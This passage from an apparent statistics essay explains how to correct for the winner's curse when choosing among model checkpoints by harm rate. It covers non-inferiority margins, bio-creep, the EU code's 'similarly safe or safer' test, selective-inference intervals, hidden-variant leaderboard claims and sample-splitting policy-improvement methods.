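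A non-inferiority test protects against this only if it corrects for the number of candidates. If 20 candidates are all exactly 2 points worse than the baseline, the chance that at least one passes a test with a 2-point margin is about a third, not 5%, for the same reason as in a test for improvement. With the Bonferroni correction, a candidate that scored the same as the baseline would pass only if the test had at least about 3,550 prompts, compared with 1,220 without the correction.

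#### Small losses that add up

Non-inferiority tests allow small losses by design, and these can add up over successive replacements, a problem medical statisticians call bio-creep. If each new model's harm rate is 1 percentage point higher than the previous model's, every replacement is within a 2-point margin, but five replacements raise the harm rate from 10% to 15%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer's repeated updates to its diagnostic software. They scored each version on how many sick patients it detected and how many healthy ones it cleared, with a margin of 5 points on both. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared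 each update only with the latest approved version let both measures fall far below where they started.

Comparing every update only with the original version did not solve the problem. In another simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered, that policy approved versions of widely varying quality. The policies that controlled the decline required each update to be acceptable when compared with every previously approved version, and limited errors across the whole series of tests.

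AI developers often compare a new model mainly with its predecessor. OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Thinking as generally on par with GPT-5.2-Thinking, with significant improvements in two categories. GPT-5.5 was then on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking, but it scored worse in some categories, and most of those lower scores could be due to either luck or a real decline. The two "on par" findings therefore do not establish that GPT-5.5 is as safe as GPT-5.2-Thinking. Comparing those two models directly on the same prompts would provide better evidence.

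### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

European rules give developers a reason to claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties, and relaxes some of its requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

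The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions in full. A developer applies them to one systemic risk at a time, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or if it has been through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

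The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
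- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

If a model qualifies, the developer does not need to have independent outside testers evaluate it for that risk, give outside researchers the free access that the code otherwise requires after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The developer must still assess the model's risks before release and give the AI Office a report that justifies the model's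 status. If the reference model loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the requirements it had skipped.

The benchmark condition concerns what a model can do. A lower score is safer because a model that knows less about pathogens can give less help to someone who wants to make one. The harm rate, which is how often a model responds unsafely, matters only under the third condition, which covers tendencies and safeguards. If a checkpoint has the lowest harm rate among 20 checkpoints by luck, that luck therefore does not help it meet the benchmark condition.

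Selection can still affect whether that condition is met. A developer that releases its most capable checkpoint will tend to overstate the checkpoint's abilities, which makes the condition harder to meet. But if a developer tries several versions and keeps the one with the lowest score on a biological weapons test, that score probably understates what the model can do.

Requiring every score to be no higher than the reference model's is strict if the tolerance is small. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would score no higher on any one test about half the time, but on all of ten unrelated tests only about once in 1,000 tries. Whether a model passes therefore depends almost entirely on how large an excess counts as "negligible", and the code gives no number.

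Suppose both models answer 40% of 400 questions correctly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the new model's true score could be up to 5.7 points higher. A developer that interpreted the required safety margin as a non-inferiority test would need a longer test, a lower score from the new model, or an argument that 5.7 points would not materially increase the risk. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, equal scores would be enough only if the test had at least about 3,250 questions. A non-inferiority test is a reasonable way to meet the requirement, but the code does not prescribe it.

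It also does not set a significance level or a minimum number of questions. The benchmarks must meet a general standard of scientific rigour. According to the European Commission's glossary, a developer may demonstrate part of this standard through, for example, large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power. The conditions do not mention correcting for the number of versions tried, and the glossary defines a model as a single version for comparisons with a reference model. A developer could therefore compare its chosen version with the reference model without counting the versions it rejected.

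The conditions also let a model that qualified as similarly safe become the reference for the next one, if it has completed the full risk assessment and meets the other requirements. Small increases in dangerous capability could then accumulate over successive comparisons, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, unless the developer also compares each new model with the original reference.

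## Confidence intervals that allow for the selection

A team can correct what it reports about the winner instead of making it harder for the winner to pass. Methods from selective inference, a branch of statistics, produce p-values and confidence intervals that remain valid when the team used the same data to choose which candidate to report on.

The ordinary 95% confidence interval is not valid for a checkpoint selected for its score. For the checkpoint with 28 unsafe responses out of 400, that interval ran from about 4.5% to 9.5%. If that checkpoint is the best of 20 equally safe ones with independent errors, such intervals contain the winner's true harm rate only about 60% of the time. They contain it only when none of the 20 measured rates is more than 1.96 standard errors below the true rate, which has probability 0.975²⁰.

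*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that resampling the prompts doesn't allow for the selection if the team keeps the same winner in every resample. Xu and colleagues avoid this mistake in their leaderboard bootstrap by picking the winner again in each resample.

### Intervals for all candidates at once

The simplest solution is to use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all 20 candidates' intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time. The winner's interval is one of the 20, so it contains the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, whatever rule the team used to choose. With the Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96, so the winner's interval runs from about 3.1% to 10.9%.

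Simultaneous intervals also let a team test several models in the final round. Machine-learning developers usually pick one model using one dataset and evaluate only that model on another. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, instead evaluate several promising models together and compute a lower limit on performance that accounts for the choice among them. They found that this led to better final models, especially when data were scarce.

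The drawback is that the interval is still centred on the winner's inflated score. Much of the added width covers the possibility that the winner is far safer than it looks, when it is more likely to be less safe. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that symmetric intervals of this kind were wider than asymmetric alternatives in all three problems they studied, one of which was the winner's curse.

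A team that needs only an upper limit on the harm rate can put the whole error allowance on that side. The limit is then 2.80 standard errors above the winner's score. The standard error is 1.5 points for a true rate of 10%, which puts the limit 4.2 points above the winner's score, at 11.2%.

### Intervals given that this candidate won

A conditional interval is based only on hypothetical repeats of the test in which the same checkpoint wins. In those repeats its score must beat the runner-up's, so the bell curve of its possible scores is cut off at the runner-up's score. The interval contains the values of the true harm rate for which the observed score would not be unusual under this shortened curve.

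The calculation is awkward, but Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, shows that it amounts to a simple rule when the candidates' p-values are independent. The winner passes if

winner's p-value ≤ error level × runner-up's p-value.

Suppose the winner has no real gain, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given that it is smaller than the runner-up's p-value, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and that value. It therefore falls in the lowest twentieth of that range 5% of the time.

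If the winner's p-value is 0.025 and the runner-up's is 0.04, the significance threshold for the winner is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, so the winner fails. If the runner-up's p-value is 0.6, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the same winner passes. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the rule.

Independence is a strong requirement because candidates that share prompts or a baseline run have correlated p-values. A team comparing such candidates would have to use the truncated normal distribution directly and supply the correlations.

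The conditional interval becomes extremely wide when the runner-up is close. Its upper limit is the true harm rate at which a score at least as good as the winner's is one-twentieth as likely as a score at least as good as the runner-up's. If the two scores are nearly the same, only a very high harm rate would make the first that much less likely than the second. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites an earlier result that the interval's average width is infinite.

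When checkpoints are similar, the runner-up usually scores close to the winner. With 20 equally safe candidates and a standard error of 1.5 points, the best two scores are about 0.7 points apart on average. Sood shows that the conditional rule has an advantage over simultaneous intervals only when some of the other candidates are worse than the null hypothesis assumes, which for a safety team means less safe than the baseline.

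### The hybrid method

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, combine the two kinds of interval to limit the damage from a close runner-up. For a 95% interval, their method has three steps:

1. Build a simultaneous interval for the winner at the stricter level of 99.5%.
2. Compute a conditional interval on the assumption that the true value lies inside the one from step 1.
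3. Set the level in step 2 so that the total chance of error is at most 5%.

The resulting interval is never wider than the one from step 1. The next table gives one-sided upper limits on the harm rate of a winning model that scored 7%, the best score among 20 models. The errors in the scores are independent, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional limit | Hybrid limit | Simultaneous limit |
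|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| 8.5% | 11.8% | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| 7.75% | 16.1% | 12.1% | 11.2% |

The last row is the most realistic for a team with many similar checkpoints, and in that row the plain simultaneous limit is the lowest of the three.

The types of interval can differ greatly in width on real data. Andrews and colleagues estimated how much children from poor families would gain from moving to the most promising neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas. On average, the ordinary intervals were 1.13 percentile points of adult income wide, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. The hybrid correction lowered the average estimated gain from 12.25 points to 10.27. They also tried shrinkage intervals, which are based on the assumption that the true values follow a bell curve. In simulations, these contained the true value between 1% and a little over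 80% of the time, depending on the area.

When there is a clear winner, the correction hardly changes the estimate. In the 1980s, an American job-training programme ran at 13 sites, and the one in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. Researchers later tried to copy it at 12 other sites and measured an average earnings loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other original sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse could not by itself explain the disappointing results.

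The hybrid method assumes normally distributed errors with known correlations. Sood extended it to other distributions, but only for independent candidates. Sood found almost no gain over a cruder method that splits the 5% error rate between a simultaneous test and a conditional test and accepts the winner if either passes. *Valuing Winners* found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in its simulations.

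#### Two meanings of 95%

A conditional interval contains the winner's true score in 95% of the tests that a particular checkpoint wins. Simultaneous and hybrid intervals contain it in 95% of all tests, but could miss it much more often in the tests that one particular checkpoint wins.

Andrews and colleagues recommend the average guarantee unless there is a specific reason to want the conditional one. That seems right for 20 interchangeable checkpoints, because a release committee cares how often its reports are wrong, not which seed won. The average guarantee is less reassuring if one candidate comes from an unusual training recipe, because the errors could then be concentrated in the tests that this recipe wins.

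### The zoom correction

Simultaneous intervals allow for all 20 candidates, including any that had no chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates on the serious contenders. It considers every possible set of true values for the 20 candidates and does the following:

1. Draw a range around each candidate's supposed true value. For a candidate far behind the best, make the range at least half as wide on each side as its distance from the best. Give all the others ranges of equal width, just wide enough that all 20 scores would fall inside their ranges 95% of the time.
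2. Keep the set of true values if the 20 observed scores do all fall inside their ranges.
3. Report the span of the winner's true value over all the sets kept.

If a candidate has almost no chance of being selected, its score almost never leaves its very wide range, so it uses up almost none of the 5% error allowance. If 18 of the 20 candidates are like this, the interval is close to the Bonferroni interval for two candidates, which extends 2.24 standard errors either side instead of the 3.02 needed for 20. If all but one are like this, it approaches the ordinary interval. The method works with any correlation between candidates.

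The simple version of the zoom correction gives the same upper limit on the harm rate as Bonferroni unless some candidate is more than four Bonferroni half-widths behind the winner. With a standard error of 1.5 points, that gap is about 18 points, so if the winner's harm rate is 7%, the other candidate's must be above 25%. Twenty finished checkpoints will rarely differ that much. The correction would be more useful for a pool that includes checkpoints saved before safety training.

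### Adding randomness to the choice

Conditional intervals get so wide because a checkpoint that leads by one response wins just as surely as one that leads by 20. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, soften the choice with a lottery. For a measured safety score s, here the share of safe responses,

chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(s / (τ × σ)),

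where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and τ controls how random the choice is. The team first decides how much measured safety it is willing to give up on average, as a multiple q of σ. Setting τ to q divided by the natural logarithm of the number of candidates keeps the average loss within that limit.

If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the earlier example with real differences, and q is 0.5, the team gives up at most 0.9 points of measured safety on average. A checkpoint 0.9 points behind the leader is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as the leader. Only 31% of a measured lead was real in that example, so the average loss in true safety would be at most about 0.3 points.

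In return, the team knows exactly how likely the lottery was to pick the chosen checkpoint under any set of scores. It can use those probabilities to correct the interval, without a sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. In a simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, conditional intervals without the lottery were almost six times as long as those with it. Choosing on half of the data gave intervals closer in length to the lottery's, but the choices were much worse. The lottery's intervals were also shorter than the zoom correction's, even though they have the stronger, conditional guarantee.

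The team has to accept the result of the draw, because the probabilities used in the correction are wrong if it draws again whenever a lower-scoring checkpoint comes up. A release committee may also find it hard to explain why it released a checkpoint that scored lower than another.

### SIREN's repeated splits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed a method called SIREN for teams that search automatically for better prompts. It begins after the search is over:

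1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take test items that the search did not use and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give higher-scoring ones more weight.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the other half, using those weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, and average the results.

A bootstrap over the test items then gives a confidence interval that allows for each item's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

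SIREN's result estimates the average score from picking a shortlisted candidate at random, with chances equal to the weights, rather than the winner's score. In the main experiments, the weights were proportional to e raised to the candidate's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate with 60% accuracy therefore got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 50%, and the result was close to a plain average of the shortlist. With the same setting, a checkpoint with a harm rate of 7% would get 3% more weight than one with 10%. A committee would learn little from that average about the harm rate of the checkpoint it is about to release.

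Another SIREN setting, the temperature, can concentrate the weight on the top candidate, but the interval then becomes less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time when the top candidate got all the weight, and at least 93.7% of the time with smoother weights.

They tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro exam, with 11 models, four search budgets and two prompt-search methods, random search and an automatic tool called DSPy. The reference in the table is the average result of SIREN's rule over 100,000 random splits. A verdict on whether the search improved on the default prompt counts as correct if it agrees with the reference.

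| Subject and search method | Best score minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Correct verdicts from the best score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

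Only part of the gap of up to 3 points is winner's curse. The best prompt on a shortlist may really be better than the average one, and the reference is close to the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation errors with differences between reporting rules.

### Intervals from e-values

An e-value measures evidence on a scale where the average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time under the null. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, an analyst with an e-value may choose the error level after seeing the data, which a p-value doesn't allow. In exchange, the evidence must be stronger. A standard conversion turns a p-value p into the e-value 0.5/√p, so reaching 20 takes a p-value of about 0.0006.

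*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses e-values to give confidence intervals for any number of candidates that a team picked from a larger pool. It builds on *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022). The team needs to know the size of the pool, but the method works with any selection rule, even an unknown one. On average, at most 5% of the reported intervals are wrong. The method covers a whole distribution, such as how often a model's response takes longer than any given time. A safety team could apply it to responses graded for severity.

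E-value intervals have no advantage for a single winner. With 400 prompts and 20 candidates, they extend about 11.1 points either side at the best setting, compared with 9.6 points for choosing on half of the prompts and testing on the other half, and 9.1 for a simultaneous correction for all 20 candidates. All three are much wider than the earlier intervals because they use a cautious formula that covers the whole distribution. E-values become useful when a team reports on a large share of a big pool. For 500 candidates out of 1,000, their intervals extend 9.5 points either side, compared with 11.5 for the simultaneous correction.

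### Which candidate is really the best

A team may also want to know whether it has picked the safest candidate. A method called multiple comparisons with the best lists the candidates that could be the safest. It compares each candidate with the best of the others and removes a candidate only if that candidate is significantly worse. The cut-off keeps the truly best candidate on the list at least 95% of the time.

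With 20 candidates, independent errors and a standard error of 1.5 points, a checkpoint has to score about 5.6 points worse than the winner before it leaves the list. If the winner scores 7%, every checkpoint that scores up to 12.6% stays. When all 20 are equally safe, nearly all of them stay on the list.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Lottery* applied multiple comparisons with the best to six capability tests, each with a list of 8 to 35 models, and found that the reported leader is often not the best model.

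A complete ranking is harder still. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a method that tests every pair of models in both directions and applies Holm's correction. For 20 checkpoints that makes 380 tests, and the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/380, or 0.00013, for any difference to be significant. With the exact McNemar test, one checkpoint would need at least 13 discordant pairs against another, all in its favour, to get a p-value that low. Models with very few failures may not have 13 discordant pairs.

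If the test can't distinguish between 15 checkpoints, the team can choose among them by capability or cost and give up little measured safety. Simultaneous intervals remain valid for a checkpoint chosen this way.

### Using an interval as a gate

The table compares the methods. Only SIREN requires test items that played no part in the choice of the shortlist.

| Method | What the 95% applies to | Dependence allowed between candidates | Width | Fresh items |
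|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | All candidates at once | Any, with Bonferroni | Grows slowly with the number of candidates | No |
| Conditional | Tests that this candidate wins | Known correlations; none for the p-value rule | Extreme if the runner-up is close | No |
| Hybrid | All tests, whoever wins | As for conditional | Never wider than a 99.5% simultaneous interval | No |
| Zoom | All tests, whoever wins | Any | Narrower than simultaneous only if some candidates are far behind | No |
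| Lottery | Tests in which the draw picks this candidate | Correlations the team can estimate | Moderate | No |
| SIREN | The weighted choice from the shortlist | Any | Similar to an ordinary interval | Yes |
| E-values | The average share of correct intervals | Any | Wide for a single winner | No |

The team can use an interval as a gate by computing one for the winner's true gain and accepting the winner only if the whole interval is above zero. With a one-sided Bonferroni interval, this rule is the same as the Bonferroni test, so using an interval doesn't make it easier for a checkpoint to pass.

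The interval is more informative than the bare result, though. The candidate with 22 fixes and 10 new failures has a measured gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.41. Because it was selected as the best of 20, the lower limit of its interval is 3 − 2.81 × 1.41, or about −1 point. The candidate fails a gate that requires improvement, but it is probably no more than 1 point less safe than the baseline. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

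SIREN's interval can't serve as a gate for a particular checkpoint, because it describes the weighted choice from the shortlist.

For a gate, conditioning on the winner has no advantage in principle. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, show that for every conditional procedure there is one on the full list of candidates that certifies at least as many and keeps the average error rate within the same limit. A procedure that keeps the error rate below 5% whichever candidate wins also keeps it below 5% on average, so requiring only the average limit never forces a procedure to certify fewer candidates.

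As with a single candidate, however, the intervals become less reliable if a committee sees only the ones for winners that passed the significance test. When a p-value is reported only if it is below 0.05, Sood's correction is to divide it by 0.05. A p-value of 0.025 for a candidate named in advance would then become 0.5. The committee should therefore also see the intervals for winners that failed.

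*Valuing Winners* found that no estimation method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected scores were the best guide to which option to pick. Removing the bias from the winner's score also made it noisier, which can leave a team unable to tell whether the winner beats the version in use.

### When outsiders don't know how many candidates there were

All of these corrections need information about the selection. Simultaneous intervals and the zoom correction need the full list of candidates, and the e-value method needs at least the number of candidates. Conditional, hybrid and lottery intervals also need the selection rule. SIREN needs the frozen shortlist and the rule for weighting it. A developer has this information if it keeps records, but outsiders usually don't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider had tested 27 private variants of a model on a public chatbot leaderboard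 before releasing one.

An outsider can still work out how many hidden candidates a claim can allow for and remain significant at the 0.05 level. Without any assumption about correlation, that number is 0.05 divided by the p-value, so a p-value of 0.025 allows for two candidates and one of 0.001 allows for 50.

Yang and Chen (2026) refine this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* by adding an assumption about how similar the hidden variants are. For instance, a claim might still hold with 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. They use the lowest correlation between any pair because one unusual variant gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score, even if the others are nearly identical. In the cases they considered, 27 related variants required the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

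Of 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next, 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden variants. One of the remaining three would lose its support if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

The correction also has to use the correlation between the scores that decided the winner. Yang and Chen trained five related models and tested them on a general knowledge exam with 14,042 questions and a mathematics test with 1,319. Across all the questions, the models' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each test equal weight, so most of the noise in the average came from the shorter mathematics test, and the correlation between the average scores was 0.46. A safety score that averages a long test and a short one equally could have the same problem, and a developer that used the higher correlation would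 correct too little.

These calculations assume that the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing any scores, so they do not cover variants it builds in response to its benchmark results.

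## Choosing candidates so that they can pass a separate test

A fresh set of prompts also protects against the winner's curse when a developer builds new variants in response to earlier results. The developer can build, score and discard any number of candidates using one set of prompts, the selection set. It then tests only the winner against the baseline, on prompts that played no part in training or choosing any candidate. The developer releases the winner if it passes and otherwise keeps the baseline.

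### Why the error level returns to 5%

A false certification requires two events. The team has to choose a candidate that is no safer than the baseline, and that candidate has to pass the fresh test. The fresh results don't depend on the choice, so the two probabilities multiply:

chance of a false certification = sum, over the candidates that are no safer, of (chance of choosing it × chance that it passes the fresh test).

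Each chance of passing is at most 5%, because an ordinary significance test guarantees this limit for any candidate that is fixed before the test and is no safer than the baseline. The sum is therefore at most 5% times the chance of choosing a candidate that is no safer. That chance can't exceed 1, so the sum is at most 5%.

This argument holds for any number of candidates, any correlation between their scores and any rule for choosing. A team could try 10,000 prompts or choose one on a hunch, and the limit would still be 5%. The winner's measured gain on the fresh set is also unbiased if the team reports it whether or not the winner passes.

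The fresh prompts must be independent of the choice. If a test writer produced ten phrasings of each request, all ten should go to the same side of the split. The team should run the baseline again on the fresh prompts, and it can use them for only one decision at this error level.

### What the split costs

Suppose one of the 20 candidates has a true gain of 3 points and the other 19 have none. As before, a candidate's verdicts differ from the baseline's on 8% of prompts, the gains have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the team chooses on 200 prompts, the safer candidate has the best score about 60% of the time. It then passes the test on another 200 prompts 45% of the time, so the team certifies it 27% of the time overall.

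| Plan | Prompts | Model responses | Chance of certifying the safer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 with Bonferroni | 400 | 8,400 | 25% |
| Test all 20 with Dunnett | 400 | 8,400 | 30% |
| Choose on 80, test on 320 | 400 | 2,240 | 20% |
| Choose on 200, test on 200 | 400 | 4,400 | 27% |
| Choose on 200, test on 2,200 | 2,400 | 8,400 | 60% |

With a fixed supply of 400 prompts, splitting them evenly works about as well as correcting for 20 candidates. It also needs about half as many responses, because only two models answer the second half. If the team can get more prompts cheaply, splitting is much better. In the last row, the safer candidate almost always passes once chosen, and the remaining failures come from choosing the wrong candidate with a small selection set.

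### High-confidence policy improvement

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used some of their data to choose a policy, which is a rule for deciding what to do in each situation, and the rest to test it against a baseline. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that looks for a better policy using only records of decisions that older policies made. The user sets a minimum level of performance and an error level, such as 5%. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum is then at most the error level. The paper reports tests on a small grid world, a standard control problem about driving a car up a hill, and a digital marketing task with real data.

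Their method already chose candidates with the coming test in mind. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the steps:

1. Split the records into a training set and a test set.
2. Using the training set, predict whether each policy would pass a test with as many records as the test set has.
3. Among the policies likely to pass, choose the one with the best predicted performance. If none is likely to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted lower confidence limit.
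4. Test that policy on the test set. If it fails, return "No Solution Found".

The tests were often weak because nobody had run the new policy. Its performance had to be estimated from the old records, with more weight given to decisions the new policy would make more often. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the decision sequence. A safety team usually avoids this problem because it can run the new checkpoint on every fresh prompt.

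In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to machine learning in general. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after an Isaac Asimov character. The user defines one or more kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the designer builds an algorithm that limits how often it returns a solution with that behaviour. A University of Massachusetts overview gives the example of three standard algorithms for predicting students' grades. When applied to data from 43,303 students, they had different average errors for men and women. A user could define a difference above some size as undesirable.

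A user might require that a checkpoint be no worse than the baseline on each of ten kinds of harm. If the checkpoint must pass all ten tests, each can use the full 5% level, because a checkpoint that is unacceptable on any one kind of harm would have to pass that test by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring all ten passes also lowers power. If a good checkpoint has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

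### Testing several candidates from a short selection set

Thomas and colleagues used only 20% of their data to choose a policy, which left more for the test but made the choice unreliable. In the running example, the safer candidate has the best score on a set of 80 prompts only a third of the time, but it is among the top three 59% of the time. If the team tests all three on the other 320 prompts, using Dunnett's correction for three comparisons, it certifies the safer candidate in about 26% of cases instead of 20%.

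Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, automate the choice of how many candidates to test. They study rules with a cutoff, such as giving a treatment to everyone whose score is above some number. Their method works as follows:

1. On 20% of the data, estimate each cutoff's gain over the baseline and its chance of passing the test.
2. Start with the cutoff most likely to pass.
3. Consider the cutoffs with larger estimated gains, beginning with those most correlated with the first. Add one only if every cutoff on the list is still predicted to pass under the stricter joint threshold.
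4. Test the whole list on the other 80%, with a threshold that allows for the correlations between the cutoffs.
5. If several pass, use all the data to pick the one with the largest estimated gain. If none passes, keep the baseline.

The joint threshold in step 4 makes the choice in step 5 safe, because it limits the chance that any bad cutoff passes. Cho and colleagues also offer a simpler version, CSPI, which tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and chance of passing.

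In one simulation the baseline was better than every alternative. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain replaced the baseline with something worse more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and the 2015 methods all kept the error rate below the level the user set, for levels from 1% to 20%.

The methods differed more in how often they found real improvements. At the 5% level, CSPI and CSPI-MT passed a cutoff more than twice as often as the 2015 method with a t-test in two simulations, and about 50% more often in an experiment based on data from 33,797 unemployed people in France. The most cautious 2015 method, which guarantees its error rate at any sample size, never passed a cutoff, even though at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline. Much of the advantage of CSPI and CSPI-MT came from less noisy estimates of the gains, so a safety team that already compares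 models on the same prompts can expect a smaller benefit from switching.

### Why the easiest gain to certify is close to the baseline

In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) use data from randomised trials to work out the trade-off between a large gain and a gain that is likely to pass a separate test. They measure how likely a gain is to pass by its expected z-score, which is the expected gain divided by its standard error. A higher z-score means a better chance of passing.

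In the case of one treatment and a control group, a new policy changes each person's chance of getting the treatment. Write mᵢ for the size of that change for person i, bᵢ for the benefit of the treatment to that person, and vᵢ for the variance of the estimate of that benefit. Then

expected z-score = sum of bᵢmᵢ / √(sum of vᵢmᵢ²).

The z-score is highest when mᵢ is proportional to bᵢ/vᵢ, so the policy should change the chance of treatment most for people with a large and precisely measured benefit. Scaling up all the changes together raises the gain and the standard error by the same factor, so the z-score stays the same until somebody's chance of treatment reaches 0 or 1. Beyond that point, any further gain lowers the z-score.

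The policy with the largest expected gain sets treatment to 0 or 1 for everyone who has anything to gain, including people whose benefit is very uncertain. Suppose two people have the same average benefit, but the standard deviation of the outcomes is 1 for one and 0.1 for the other. With the numbers Bastani and colleagues use, this policy has an expected z-score of only 2, while the highest possible is about 10. The policy with the highest expected z-score, which is easier to certify, leaves treatment almost unchanged for the person whose outcomes vary more.

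The method was tested on data from a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. The training set had 474,667 people and the test set had 203,429. Choosing the message that looked best for each person was predicted to raise vaccinations by 20%, but the increase on the test set was 3.5% and was not significant. A policy chosen so that it could pass the test also had an increase of 3.5%, which was significant at the 95% confidence level. Another had about half that increase and was significant at the 99% level.

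Bastani and colleagues describe those two policies by their test results. If they also chose the policies by those results, the confidence levels do not account for that selection. To avoid this, they recommend fixing the trade-off before the test, using the smallest acceptable gain and z-score. In their simulation of refugee placement, with 9,455 people in the test set, their method found no significant gain when no placement could improve employment. When location had a small effect, the method found gains significant at the 99% level, while the policy with the largest predicted gain did not achieve a significant one.

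A checkpoint usually replaces the baseline for every request, so a safety team can't adjust the change person by person. But a test on shared prompts has a similar preference, because each changed verdict adds noise. Consider two candidates on a fresh set of 400 prompts:

- Candidate A fixes 2% of the verdicts and causes no new failures, so its true gain is 2 points. It passes about 90% of the time.
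- Candidate B fixes 7.5% and causes new failures on 4.5%, so its true gain is 3 points. It passes only about half the time.

A team should choose B if it wants the lowest harm rate, but A if it wants to pass the test. CSPI's rule also favours A, because 90% of 2 points is more than 50% of 3 points.

### Keeping the baseline where the evidence is thin

A policy can also improve on the baseline in some situations and copy it in the rest. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) trains a policy to follow the baseline wherever there is too little data. The resulting policy may not be the best possible one, but it comes with a probabilistic guarantee of improvement.

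The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds the policy that looks best and collects others that look almost as good. Where these policies disagree, it treats the evidence as weak and abstains, leaving the decision to the baseline. A small reward for abstaining controls how often this happens. The method tries five reward levels in turn, tests each resulting policy on separate data with a Bonferroni correction for the five tests, and returns the first policy that passes.

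In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than either the 2015 methods or a simple rule that tests only the policy with the best estimated performance. With 500 or fewer, the simple rule did better.

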